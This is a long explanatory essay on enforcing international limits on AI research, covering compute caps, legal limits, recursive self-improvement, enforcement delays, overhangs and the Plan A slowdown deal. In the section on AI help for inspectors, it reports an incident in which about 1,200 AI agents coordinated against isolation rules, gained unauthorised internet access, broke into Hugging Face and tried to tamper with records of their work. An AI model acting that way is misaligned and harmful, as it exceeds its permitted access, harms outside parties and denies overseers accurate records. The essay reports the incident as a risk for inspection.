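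Once anyone with enough chips can use an AI model to do forbidden research, governments have to control who gets such models. Scher first suggests not building them. An agreement could, for example, limit code to 5% of a model's training data and set a maximum score on tests of AI research ability. But leading companies already use AI to write most of their code, so these limits would come too late for existing models. Tests also can't prove that a model is unable to do research.

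Governments would then have to keep existing models from spreading by requiring better security against theft and restricting the release of weights. If open models stay about four months behind the leaders, governments will have only that long to stop someone from releasing a model that can automate research after the first one is built.

People can also use a company's model without having its weights, so companies would need to block requests for forbidden research. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that leading American companies have had mixed success at detecting and preventing misuse. Scher thinks companies could fairly easily add AI research to the uses they already forbid, but would find it hard to prove to foreign inspectors that their filters covered everything. An alternative is to let monitored chips run only approved models. The closest precedent is copy protection for films and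 software, which has a poor record. Neither measure affects chips that inspectors don't know about.

Keeping methods secret could also help. In 1940, physicists in the United States withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made faulty measurements, rejected graphite, and relied on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. However, the basic science behind the atomic bomb was already public, as many of the methods behind today's AI are, so secrecy would probably delay a violator without stopping one.

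### Free speech and surveillance

US courts might strike down restrictions on research. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the constitutional right to free speech probably protects algorithms but not model weights. Classifying AI research as secret would be a "prior restraint", a ban on speech before it is published. Courts allow this only if publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

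In 1971 the government failed to meet that standard when it tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 it persuaded a district court to block a magazine article about how to make a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the question. The destructive power of hydrogen bombs was already well known, whereas to block the publication of AI research, the government would have to rely largely on predictions about the dangers of more advanced AI.

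Limits on chips are legally safer because hardware isn't speech. Mark and Scher also think courts would probably accept a licensing system for releasing models if it had clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal. American law may therefore make it easier to stop a company from releasing a model that can do research than to stop a professor from publishing a better training method. If the United States signed an agreement and a court then struck down the research rules, the country could be in breach of the agreement.

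AI systems currently have no right to free speech, which removes one objection to monitoring them. But their users do, and inspectors who read the work of an AI system doing research may also read its users' private questions and ideas.

Governments could also misuse powers to monitor and search researchers. Scher accepts that some of his mechanisms could help a government repress political opponents or suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues reply that the present path is more dangerous, because as few as one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligent AI. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. Only people who think superintelligence may arrive fairly soon will find this argument persuasive, and even they could reject particular powers as unnecessary.

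Some changes would make the restrictions less intrusive. The earlier draft would have let inspectors monitor researchers' whereabouts, while the later one mentions only their employment. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet nuclear scientists. Paying all 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies $1 million a year would cost $5 billion, about a tenth of what OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026. Paying them would also leave fewer unemployed experts for a secret project to recruit, but this would matter much less once AI could replace those experts.

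## Allowing for the speed of automated research

Inspectors who are just quick enough today would be ten times too slow if AI research sped up tenfold. Researchers disagree about whether that could happen, largely because they disagree about whether a shortage of compute would hold automated researchers back. How much automated research depends on compute also affects how well limits on compute would work.

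### The feedback loop

Automated research can speed itself up in four steps:

1. A company builds an AI system that can do AI research.
2. It runs many copies of the system, which enlarges its research workforce.
3. The larger workforce finds better methods.
4. The company uses these methods to build a more capable system, or to run more copies on the same chips, and returns to step 2.

AI already speeds up AI research to some extent, but people still do essential parts of the work, so better AI speeds up only the rest. As AI takes over more tasks, each improvement in AI speeds up more of the research.

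Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of automated researchers on OpenAI, which has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. An AI system writes about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher one day:

10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Assuming about one researcher per chip gives the low end of this range.

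More researchers do not guarantee faster progress. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need compute, and models need data. Some tasks may be hard to automate. And some steps take time no matter how many researchers there are. Training runs, for example, can last three months or more.

### Returns to research effort

Economists describe the first of these obstacles with r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes AI four times as efficient, so the same chips can run four times as many researchers. Progress accelerates because the number of researchers grows by more than the effort did. If r is 0.5,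 doubling the effort yields only 41% more researchers, and progress gradually slows. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady pace.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for three fields in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), using the number of published papers as a measure of effort. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for computer vision (0.7 to 2.1) and reinforcement learning (0.4 to 2.7) extend below 1.

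Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how quickly research might accelerate after full automation. In their model, A is the quality of AI software, λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β), and r = λ ÷ β

Averaging across the three fields gives 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. A tenfold acceleration takes about 8.5 doublings. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate, nine doublings take about a year and a half:

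4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Most of this acceleration comes late. In the same model, the pace doubles after about nine and a half months, reaches five times its starting level after 15 months, and ten times after 17. A government that responded when the pace had doubled would have more than seven months before the pace reached ten times its starting level, but only two months if it waited until the pace had increased fivefold.

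The exact timing is uncertain. The 8.5 doublings amount to a 360-fold improvement in software without any new chips, and nobody knows whether that much is possible. The historical data also come from years when companies were rapidly adding compute, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from chips. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements in post-training, and including them would raise r.

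The result also depends on how researchers measure effort. Ho and Whitfill tried using OpenAI's compute and staff instead of papers. With yearly growth rates (in logarithms) of 1.1 for efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff, and two thirds of the weight on compute, r comes out just below 1:

1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

### Whether compute is a bottleneck

The 17-month calculation assumes that only the difficulty of finding ideas slows researchers down. But researchers also have to test their ideas. If the number of chips stays the same, millions of automated researchers may have to wait for the few experiments those chips can run.

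The main question is how well research labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for missing compute, for example because researchers choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. If it is below 1, the amount of compute limits how much research can be done, however many researchers there are. At zero, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

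Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how much compute companies used per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their two models gave opposite answers:

- **Counting raw compute**, the elasticity is 2.58. Compute became much cheaper and companies used far more of it per employee, as they would if it could easily replace labour.
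- **Counting near-frontier experiments**, it is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The second model assumes that researchers need to test ideas at close to the scale of the largest training runs. Those runs grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that labour could not replace them. In this model, an explosion driven by software alone would require ideas to get easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

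Neither result is strong evidence, because the data are only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

Ho and Whitfill consider a case in between, with an elasticity of exactly 1 and compute accounting for two thirds of research effort. This cuts r to a third of its original value. The estimate for language models falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, and the other central estimates all fall below 1.

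Other work supports both sides. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the methods most helpful to large models also take the most compute to find and test. Forethought replies, in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, that better algorithms have historically made experiments cheaper too. But cheaper experiments do not help in Whitfill and Wu's second model, because better algorithms also make the largest training runs more efficient, and experiments have to keep up with those runs. To get around this, automated researchers would have to get better at predicting the results of large runs from small tests.

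Even if compute is a bottleneck, research could still speed up a great deal before reaching the ceiling. The blog post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which unlimited AI labour speeds up software progress about 30-fold. If compute and labour are equally important at the start, the ceiling for an elasticity σ below 1 is:

maximum speedup = 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

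| Elasticity | Maximum speedup with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |

Enforcers therefore need to know the value of the elasticity, not just whether it is below 1. A value of 0.5 would make automated research fairly manageable, while 0.83 would allow more acceleration than almost any inspection system could handle.

### How close research is to sustaining its own acceleration

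Several papers from 2026 try to measure the loop or find its limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that acceleration would sustain itself, without more people or compute, if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The fourfold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported is probably too high, but even this works out at only 9% a point:

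4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

The loop was therefore probably too weak to sustain itself over that period. But 9% is an average, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones did. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The paper also predicts temporary spurts, because AI will improve some parts of model training much more than others. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, better code can at most double the program's speed.

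*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two kinds of progress needed for a self-sustaining acceleration. AI has to become able to do more research tasks, and it has to become cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do. The first seems to be happening fast enough, with estimated returns of 3.45 against a threshold of 1, while the second is borderline at 1.07. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but the simulations only reflect the spread of published estimates, so this figure is not a 49% probability. The model also leaves out experimental compute and full automation, so it can't settle the bottleneck dispute.

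The paper suggests that a government could prevent runaway acceleration by slowing efficiency gains, because a reduction of about 6% would bring returns down to 1. This would be very hard to enforce because the 95% interval for those returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so inspectors could not tell whether a company had made a 6% reduction.

The start of a self-sustaining acceleration may also be hard to notice. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows that improvements can begin to build on one another before progress looks unusually fast, and that extra spending can produce fast progress without this effect. Improvements can also reinforce one another across companies. Suppose each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Neither company's improvement would sustain itself alone, but each unit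 leads to 1.1 more across the two companies. A regulator that assessed each company separately would miss the acceleration.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that the most important neglected quantity is the generation time, the time one trip around the loop takes. It might be seconds for the software that surrounds a model, months for pretraining, and decades for a new way of making chips. Ord shows that research cannot reach infinite speed unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, although the model behind the 17-month calculation, taken literally, reaches it after 19 months. He thinks it more likely that research will speed up until it reaches some minimum generation time, continue at a fast but steady growth rate, and eventually level off.

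Testing may set that minimum. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), self-improvement may stall because companies cannot expand feedback and evaluation fast enough at the quality they need. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) also lists the rising cost of checking improvements as a possible constraint, and notes that a larger gain in one generation need not make the next generation arrive sooner.

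Ord's argument gives some support to the rule that companies wait nine months before using a new model for research. The rule would set a minimum generation time for the loop that runs through new models, so that loop could not run away, whatever the elasticity. Faster loops, such as improving the software around an older model, would continue.

### What the dispute means for limits on compute

These papers contain little about enforcement, so the consequences below are inferred from their models. If compute is the bottleneck, limits on research compute will constrain research more after automation than before, because compute will be the only scarce input. If labour can replace compute, the same limits will constrain research less.

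Suppose a government halves the research compute of a company where AI does all the research. The company can run half as many AI researchers and half as many experiments, so its research effort halves at first, however easily AI labour can replace experiments. This starts to matter when AI researchers need half as much compute to run, because the company can then run as many of them as before the cut. If their labour can replace experiments, they can make up for most of the lost compute, and the government has to cut again. If not, the company still has too few experiments, and the cap continues to slow it down.

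A cap on the size of single runs could loosen the compute bottleneck on research, while a cap on total research compute would tighten it. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest runs, so if a cap halves the size of those runs, the same research compute is enough for twice as many such experiments.

The dispute over whether compute is the bottleneck matters even more for hidden sites. If it is, inspectors can tolerate missing a site with 1,000 chips for some time, but if it isn't, they have to find sites that are almost impossible to detect.

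Governments can't currently tell how tightly compute will limit automated research. It probably limits research to some extent, since companies spend so much on experiments, but the present evidence is consistent with either a ceiling of twice today's pace or one of 30 times. Governments could reasonably cap total research compute and expect to tighten the cap, but it would be reckless to accept slower inspections on the assumption that compute will hold research back.

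### How far a violator gets during a delay

A six-week delay between a breach and the response allows six weeks of progress at today's pace. If research moves twice as fast, which might be typical of the transition, the same delay allows progress that would take 12 weeks today. If it moves ten times as fast, which is possible after automation if little else holds research back, the delay allows progress that would take 60 weeks today.

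No government has yet enforced an international limit on AI, so nobody knows how long a response would take. The nearest examples are METR's assessment of Anthropic, the Super Micro charges and the restriction of Nvidia's H20, and they suggest that six weeks would be quick.

| Delay | Today's pace | Double | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (site access under MIRI's draft agreement) | 1 day | 2 days | 10 days |
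| 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 60 weeks |
| 11 weeks (METR's assessment) | 11 weeks | 22 weeks | 2.1 years |
| 10 months (Super Micro) | 10 months | 20 months | 8.3 years |
| 18 months (H20) | 18 months | 3 years | 15 years |

A government can also start by deciding how much progress from a breach it is willing to tolerate. If the limit is six weeks of progress at today's pace, a tenfold acceleration leaves it just over four days to find the breach, decide what to do and stop the work. The 24-hour deadline for access would use up about a quarter of that time.

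The figures in the last column may be too low, because research could keep speeding up during the delay. In Chan and colleagues' model, a six-week delay that began when research was ten times as fast as today would allow about two years of progress at today's pace, compared with 60 weeks if the speed stayed constant. However, the model is least reliable at that point, because the research speed it predicts is approaching infinity.

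A hidden project may be less dangerous because it may be much slower than a leading company. If progress were proportional to compute, a site with a hundredth of the company's chips would move at a tenth of today's pace even when the company moved at ten times today's pace. In six weeks, the site would make only about four days of progress at today's pace. The most dangerous violator would then be a large company breaking the rules at a declared site, where inspectors have the best chance of noticing.

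The time needed to train each new model may also help enforcement. If training takes three months, inspectors who respond within six weeks can stop a violator before the model is finished and can help build the next one. But post-training can be much quicker, and the violator would keep any methods it had found before it was stopped.

Governments can't respond much faster by improvising. Chan and colleagues note that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish and that an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. They propose preparing responses in advance, including procedures agreed with data centre operators for pausing particular research workloads. Officials who already had the authority to order such a pause could start it within hours and investigate afterwards.

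### AI help for inspectors

Inspectors could use automated labour too. Chan and colleagues' estimate implies that 1% of OpenAI's capacity to run AI systems would give inspectors the equivalent of about 200,000 expert researchers, or 20,000 at the low end. That is far more than any government could hire. The AI systems could check a company's records continuously and draft a case for officials within minutes. As AI improved, the inspectors' systems would also become faster and cheaper.

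But AI would speed up only some of the work. Suppose a six-week response consists of three weeks reading records, one week getting access to a site and two weeks reaching a decision. If AI does the reading ten times as fast, the total falls to 3.3 weeks:

3 ÷ 10 + 1 + 2 = 3.3

If research ran at ten times today's pace, the violator would still make 33 weeks of progress, or 30 weeks even if reading were instant. Automated inspection is therefore most valuable when governments have also shortened the steps that people carry out. Chan and colleagues propose using AI in government decisions as well, but officials may be reluctant to let an AI recommend shutting down a rival's data centre, and the rival would be even less willing to accept the recommendation.

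Inspectors would also need to trust their own AI systems and the records those systems read. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, about 1,200 of its AI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Chan and colleagues, they also tried to tamper with the records of their own work. Inspectors could reduce this risk by storing logs where neither the company nor its AI systems could change them. They might also use approved older models, though these might not understand the newest research.

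### Measurements that would settle the dispute

A company could measure the elasticity directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then comparing their progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, which would be cheaper and closer to the situation that matters. Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few companies have enough compute to do this at the frontier.

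A much cheaper option would be to survey research managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If they expected about 50% more from either one and 100% more from both, labour and compute would be good substitutes. If they expected almost no gain from either one alone, the two would be strong complements. However, managers have no experience with millions of automated researchers, and a company facing a compute cap might prefer answers that made the cap look unnecessary.

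Governments could also require companies to report some basic figures:

- **Research spending**, divided among people, experiments and running AI researchers. There are almost no public data on the last of these.
- **Efficiency gains in frontier models.** In the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, knowing this rate alone removes 45% of the uncertainty about a self-sustaining acceleration, while knowing the other five inputs together removes 24%.
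- **Generation times**, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, as Ord suggests.

Companies would also have to show that improvements build on one another. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a useful test for this. An AI research agent repeatedly rewrites itself, and every version gets the same budget, so a better result can't come from extra compute. The researchers look for several successive improvements, test them on tasks that weren't used to select them, and compare the agent with a strong human-designed one. Running the same test on a company's full research process would take much longer but come closer to measuring the self-improvement loop itself.

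A cap on research compute would also provide evidence about whether compute limits progress. If a company's progress stayed slow for a year after the cap took effect, compute would probably be the bottleneck. If progress recovered as AI became cheaper to run, labour would be replacing compute, and the government would need to tighten the cap. To learn this in time, the government would have to introduce the cap while research was still slow enough to allow a year of observation.

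## Keeping a slowdown in force after it begins

A limit that governments can enforce on its first day may be much harder to enforce three years later, even if inspectors make no mistakes. Factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods, while the limit only stops companies from fully using them. This creates an overhang, a jump in capability that becomes available to anyone who breaks the limit.

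### How an overhang builds

Suppose governments freeze AI at the level of a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train, which 100,000 H100-class chips can do in about a month. Under the table's assumptions, training becomes three times as efficient each year and leading companies' stocks of chips grow 2.5-fold a year, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows 7.5-fold a year.

| Years after the freeze | Jump in effective compute for a leading company that breaks it | Chips needed to reach the frozen level in a month | Cost at the H100's launch price |
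|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100,000 | $3.4 billion |
| 1 | 7.5 times | 33,000 | $1.1 billion |
| 2 | 56 times | 11,000 | $380 million |
| 4 | 3,200 times | 1,200 | $42 million |

As felipecalerof points out, both trends make enforcement harder. The growing jump increases the reward for cheating. The falling cost gives inspectors more actors to watch, because only a few governments and very large companies can afford to cheat at $3.4 billion, but many universities and medium-sized firms can at $42 million.

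Governments can reduce some of the overhang by gradually raising the ceiling on effective compute. If they let it triple each year, the jump when the limit ended after two years would be about 6-fold instead of 56-fold. A tax on research compute also reduces some of the overhang, since its effect weakens over time. Otherwise, governments would have to prevent the overhang by restricting chip factories and research, which felipecalerof expects to be very costly.

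### Why a short early pause may add no useful time

Time is most valuable when AI is close to a dangerous level but has not reached it, partly because researchers can then study systems much like the ones they worry about. felipecalerof calls this stage the critical window and argues that a short pause before it begins may do nothing to lengthen it.

The best-known proposal for a short pause is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for six months without training any model more powerful than GPT-4. Suppose the critical window covers a year of progress at the normal pace. A six-month pause that ends well before the window would delay its start, but the window would still last 12 months.

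A pause could even shorten the window. Suppose the pause leaves an overhang worth four months of progress, which companies use up by advancing at double speed for four months. If the window opens just as the pause ends, they make eight months' worth of progress in the first four months and the remaining four months' worth at the normal pace. The window then lasts eight months instead of 12. By contrast, a slowdown that halved the pace throughout the window would make it last 24 months.

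The argument applies only to pauses that end too soon. A pause inside the window adds time there, and an early pause may still be worthwhile if governments use it to build inspection systems. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by someone who helped write the AI Futures Project's plan, makes the related point that a badly run early pause can use up political support and a country's lead while the world's stock of chips keeps growing. The author still thinks a simple slowdown would probably be better than none.

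### When an overhang shrinks

An overhang stops growing if technical progress slows by itself. Good ideas may become harder to find, or chips and algorithms may approach physical or theoretical limits. felipecalerof suggests that governments could raise a cap slowly until larger training runs would be impractical even without the cap, for example because signals took too long to travel between chips. Nobody knows when that would happen, so it is a poor basis for an agreement that has to work in the next few years.

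Stopping chip production could shrink the overhang sooner. A participant in the discussion of the plan believed that most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, the overhang would shrink as long as algorithmic efficiency improved by less than 25% a year:

0.8 × 1.25 = 1

Even the lower estimates of recent progress are well above 25%. A halt in chip production would therefore have to come with a large reduction in research.

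### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is the most detailed public plan for keeping a slowdown in force. In its story, the US and China agree to slow down just before AI research takes off, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents this strategy, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a forecast. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, and his colleagues give Plan A or something similar a 5 to 20% chance, according to an interview with him, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

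The deal has five main parts:

- **Control of chips.** The two countries jointly supervise chip production and move existing chips to data centres that both can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, puts the share of chips they could trace at 98.5%.
- **A shared ceiling.** After a temporary halt in training, both countries raise the permitted level of capability together. They stop again in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to study how to make more powerful systems safe.
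- **Published research.** Companies publish their training methods but keep model weights secret. Outsiders can then spot dangerous work, and companies gain less from inventing better algorithms because competitors can copy them.
- **More compute.** Improvements come mainly from additional chips, while regulators hold back new algorithms.
- **Mutual destruction of compute.** If the deal collapses, each country's new data centres are within easy reach of the other, which can make sure that nobody uses them to race ahead.

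*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends the decision to add chips during a slowdown, arguing that chips are much easier to keep out of secret projects than algorithms are. Extra compute also lets companies choose safer but less efficient designs. For example, they could keep using models that reason in readable text even though models that reason in internal numbers would need less compute.

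Publishing research gives outsiders information they need for safety decisions, but it also helps secret projects, which makes a slowdown harder to enforce. The same author estimates that if companies published their methods, secret projects could use 38% of all AI progress, and the outside world would get 90% of the information relevant to safety decisions. Those figures would fall to 24% and 40% if auditors released only filtered reports, and to 7% and zero if auditors worked in near-total isolation. These are personal estimates, but they show why the group relies on limiting secret projects' compute instead of keeping algorithms from them.

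The paper estimates that even a well-run deal would have a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years, and a 20% chance that a secret project would overtake it or be about to. If the risk of breakdown were the same every year, it would be about 7% a year, and roughly one deal in five would fail within three years. The record of arms control makes this plausible. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, while the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades before they lapsed in 2026.

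### How fast a broken deal could unravel

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the extra chips are like dry tinder: they do no harm while the deal holds but would make an intelligence explosion much faster if it failed. His calculation uses the AI Futures Project's own assumptions. Compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year for three years from 2030, then by another 0.7 over one year and about 0.2 a year for six years:

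10^(0.7 × 3) ≈ 126 times by the start of 2033

10^(0.7 + 0.2 × 6) ≈ 79 times more by 2040

Davidson rounds each figure to 100. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast:

5^2 = 25 times as fast in 2033

5^4 = 625, or about 600 times as fast in 2040

An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

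Better software could add to the jump. Regulators would ban the most dangerous published algorithms, so a violator would have a list of methods to try. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start an intelligence explosion. Each might then be tempted to break the deal first, for fear that another was about to.

The 600-fold figure is probably too high. A reader of Forethought's essay objected that some steps take time however many chips a company has, because researchers have to see the results of one experiment before they can plan the next. If an explosion takes ten rounds of training and testing, and each round includes three days of work that nobody can speed up, it would take at least a month. That is still about 12 times as fast as an explosion that takes a year, so the objection lowers the extreme figure but doesn't remove the problem. Kokotajlo likewise says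 that a race after the deal failed might begin with 10 to 100 times as much compute, which by his group's rule would make it 5 to 25 times as fast.

How much harm the extra chips do depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson notes that a faster intelligence explosion would be little worse for someone who thinks an ordinary one would almost certainly cause human extinction. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, building 100 times as many chips could remove the main obstacle. The unresolved dispute over whether compute limits AI research therefore matters here too, but this time the danger is greater if it does.

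### Whether the threat to destroy chips would work

Plan A depends on the United States and China each threatening to destroy the other's compute, which is known as mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Chips would also stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted message from the rival country. Davidson doubts that the threat would prevent a breach.

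**Detecting a breach.** If an intelligence explosion takes two weeks, a violator who goes unnoticed for three days is already about a fifth of the way through. If it takes less than a day, it could be over before inspectors with a right to access within 24 hours reach the site. The violator could also copy its new models and methods elsewhere before losing its data centres, and use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson proposes training AI systems everywhere to refuse to look for these weaknesses, but admits that people who want to strengthen the monitoring have to look for them too.

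**Acting fast enough.** A government planning to break the deal could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism, then disrupt the rival's forces and fly in troops to defend its own data centres. Keeping each country's military away from its own sites would make this harder. The arrangement gets more complicated if a third power catches up. If Europe, for example, had to put some data centres within China's reach and some within America's, the United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's compute without China's help, and China and Europe could break the deal together.

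Davidson considers governments' willingness to punish a breach the most serious problem. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Under a slowdown deal, the same fear would discourage a government from punishing a breach. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own to retaliation, or keep its own and join the race.

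If the deal broke down, a country might prefer joining the race to carrying out its threat to destroy the other's compute. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%. Both also keep some chips in "cold storage", which would survive if the deal failed and are divided as compute was before it began, with 80% for the United States and 8% for China. Carrying out the threat would therefore reduce China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth. The two countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding. Both governments would need to remain convinced, through several changes of leader, that a fast intelligence explosion was worse than losing most of their industry.

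*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* accepts that adding compute without a reliable way to destroy it could be worse than having no slowdown. It therefore proposes making destruction as easy as possible. The United States could not defend a data centre in Mongolia against China, so if the deal collapsed, it would probably destroy the chips itself to keep China from seizing them, and neither side would have to bomb the site. If the data centres were further from China, the two sides would be more likely to fight over them, or to leave them standing because attacking them was too much trouble.

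This is a good answer to the fear that enforcement would start a war. It is less convincing about willingness, because China would still have to move first and would still end up with a tenth of America's compute. Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree. A reader quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if planners had chosen Canada because it was an easy target.

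The threat could also be misused. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that either country could use it to cripple the other's economy for reasons unrelated to AI. China might do so if its own economy depended less on AI chips. Davidson suggests taking the decision out of human hands, by having highly reliable AI systems attack data centres as soon as they detect a violation. That would solve the problem of willingness but make errors far more costly. If such a system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one in ten years would be nearly 10%:

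1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096

### Small breaches that nobody punishes

A threat this large is also little use against minor violations. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how governments would monitor and destroy compute but gives no procedures for making decisions. Disputes about what the rules allow may be much more common than open defection.

One participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion imagined how a slowdown might weaken. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a dataset that makes its model more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become more capable, but standard tests do not show it. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints. By the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the technique. Later tests suggest that it may make models more deceptive.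 The president then has to persuade several governments to give up a technique their companies already use.

The participant thought that rules of this kind could slow progress by at most a factor of two, and that the companies and countries most willing to bend them would gain an advantage. He had more confidence in governments' ability to control chips, factories and machines. Publishing research would help regulators notice when the rules were being bent, but it would not make them act. Romeo Dean, one of Plan A's authors, has reportedly accepted that slowing algorithmic progress has to depend mostly on regulation rather than transparency.

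### Freezing hardware, or dismantling it

Davidson leans towards the opposite arrangement, in which governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, then let software improve slowly. The overhang would be smaller because the stock of chips would not grow. If the policy turned out badly, governments could switch to adding chips. Switching in the other direction would mean destroying very valuable data centres and factories, which people would resist.

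The main drawbacks are that new algorithms can leak to secret projects and that more efficient models may be harder to understand. Davidson would reduce leaks by improving security and favouring algorithms that work well only at very large scale or on specialised hardware. He is unsure which arrangement is safer overall.

The AI Futures Project has conceded part of his case. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a co-author of the plan, says that a version that limited compute instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce. The group worries most about secret projects. Suppose one has hidden 0.5% of the world's compute, the group's median estimate for a competent Chinese attempt. If the declared stock grows 100-fold while the hidden stock stays the same, the hidden share falls to 0.005%. If governments freeze the declared stock, the share stays at 0.5%. Growth in declared compute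 therefore makes a secret project less dangerous, although it also makes a collapse of the slowdown more dangerous.

A third option is to dismantle the supply chain. One participant in the project's online discussion proposed destroying a large share of existing chips, along with the most advanced factories and their EUV machines, and dispersing the engineers who know how to build them. He estimated that rebuilding all this and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive a failed agreement. China's attempt to build its own EUV machines began in about 2019 and is still under way, which gives some support to the estimate of 10 years.

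The team behind Plan A replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world with little other compute. They said that by 2040 the project might have made its algorithms 10 or 100 times as efficient and be close to automating AI research. The participant answered that the project's chips would wear out, that spies would probably find it, and that even a very capable AI would need factories and robots that outsiders could see. He thought a secret project would be more dangerous under Plan A, because it could use its AI to seize part of a huge existing stock of chips and robots.

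| | Let chips grow, hold back software | Freeze chips, let software improve slowly | Dismantle the chip supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a race if the deal fails | Fastest | Slower | Slowest, perhaps delayed 10 to 20 years |
| Share held by a project that hid 0.5% of compute | 0.005% after 100-fold growth | 0.5% | About 5% if governments destroy 90% of declared chips |
| Changing course later | Destroy chips and factories | Build more chips | Rebuild the industry |

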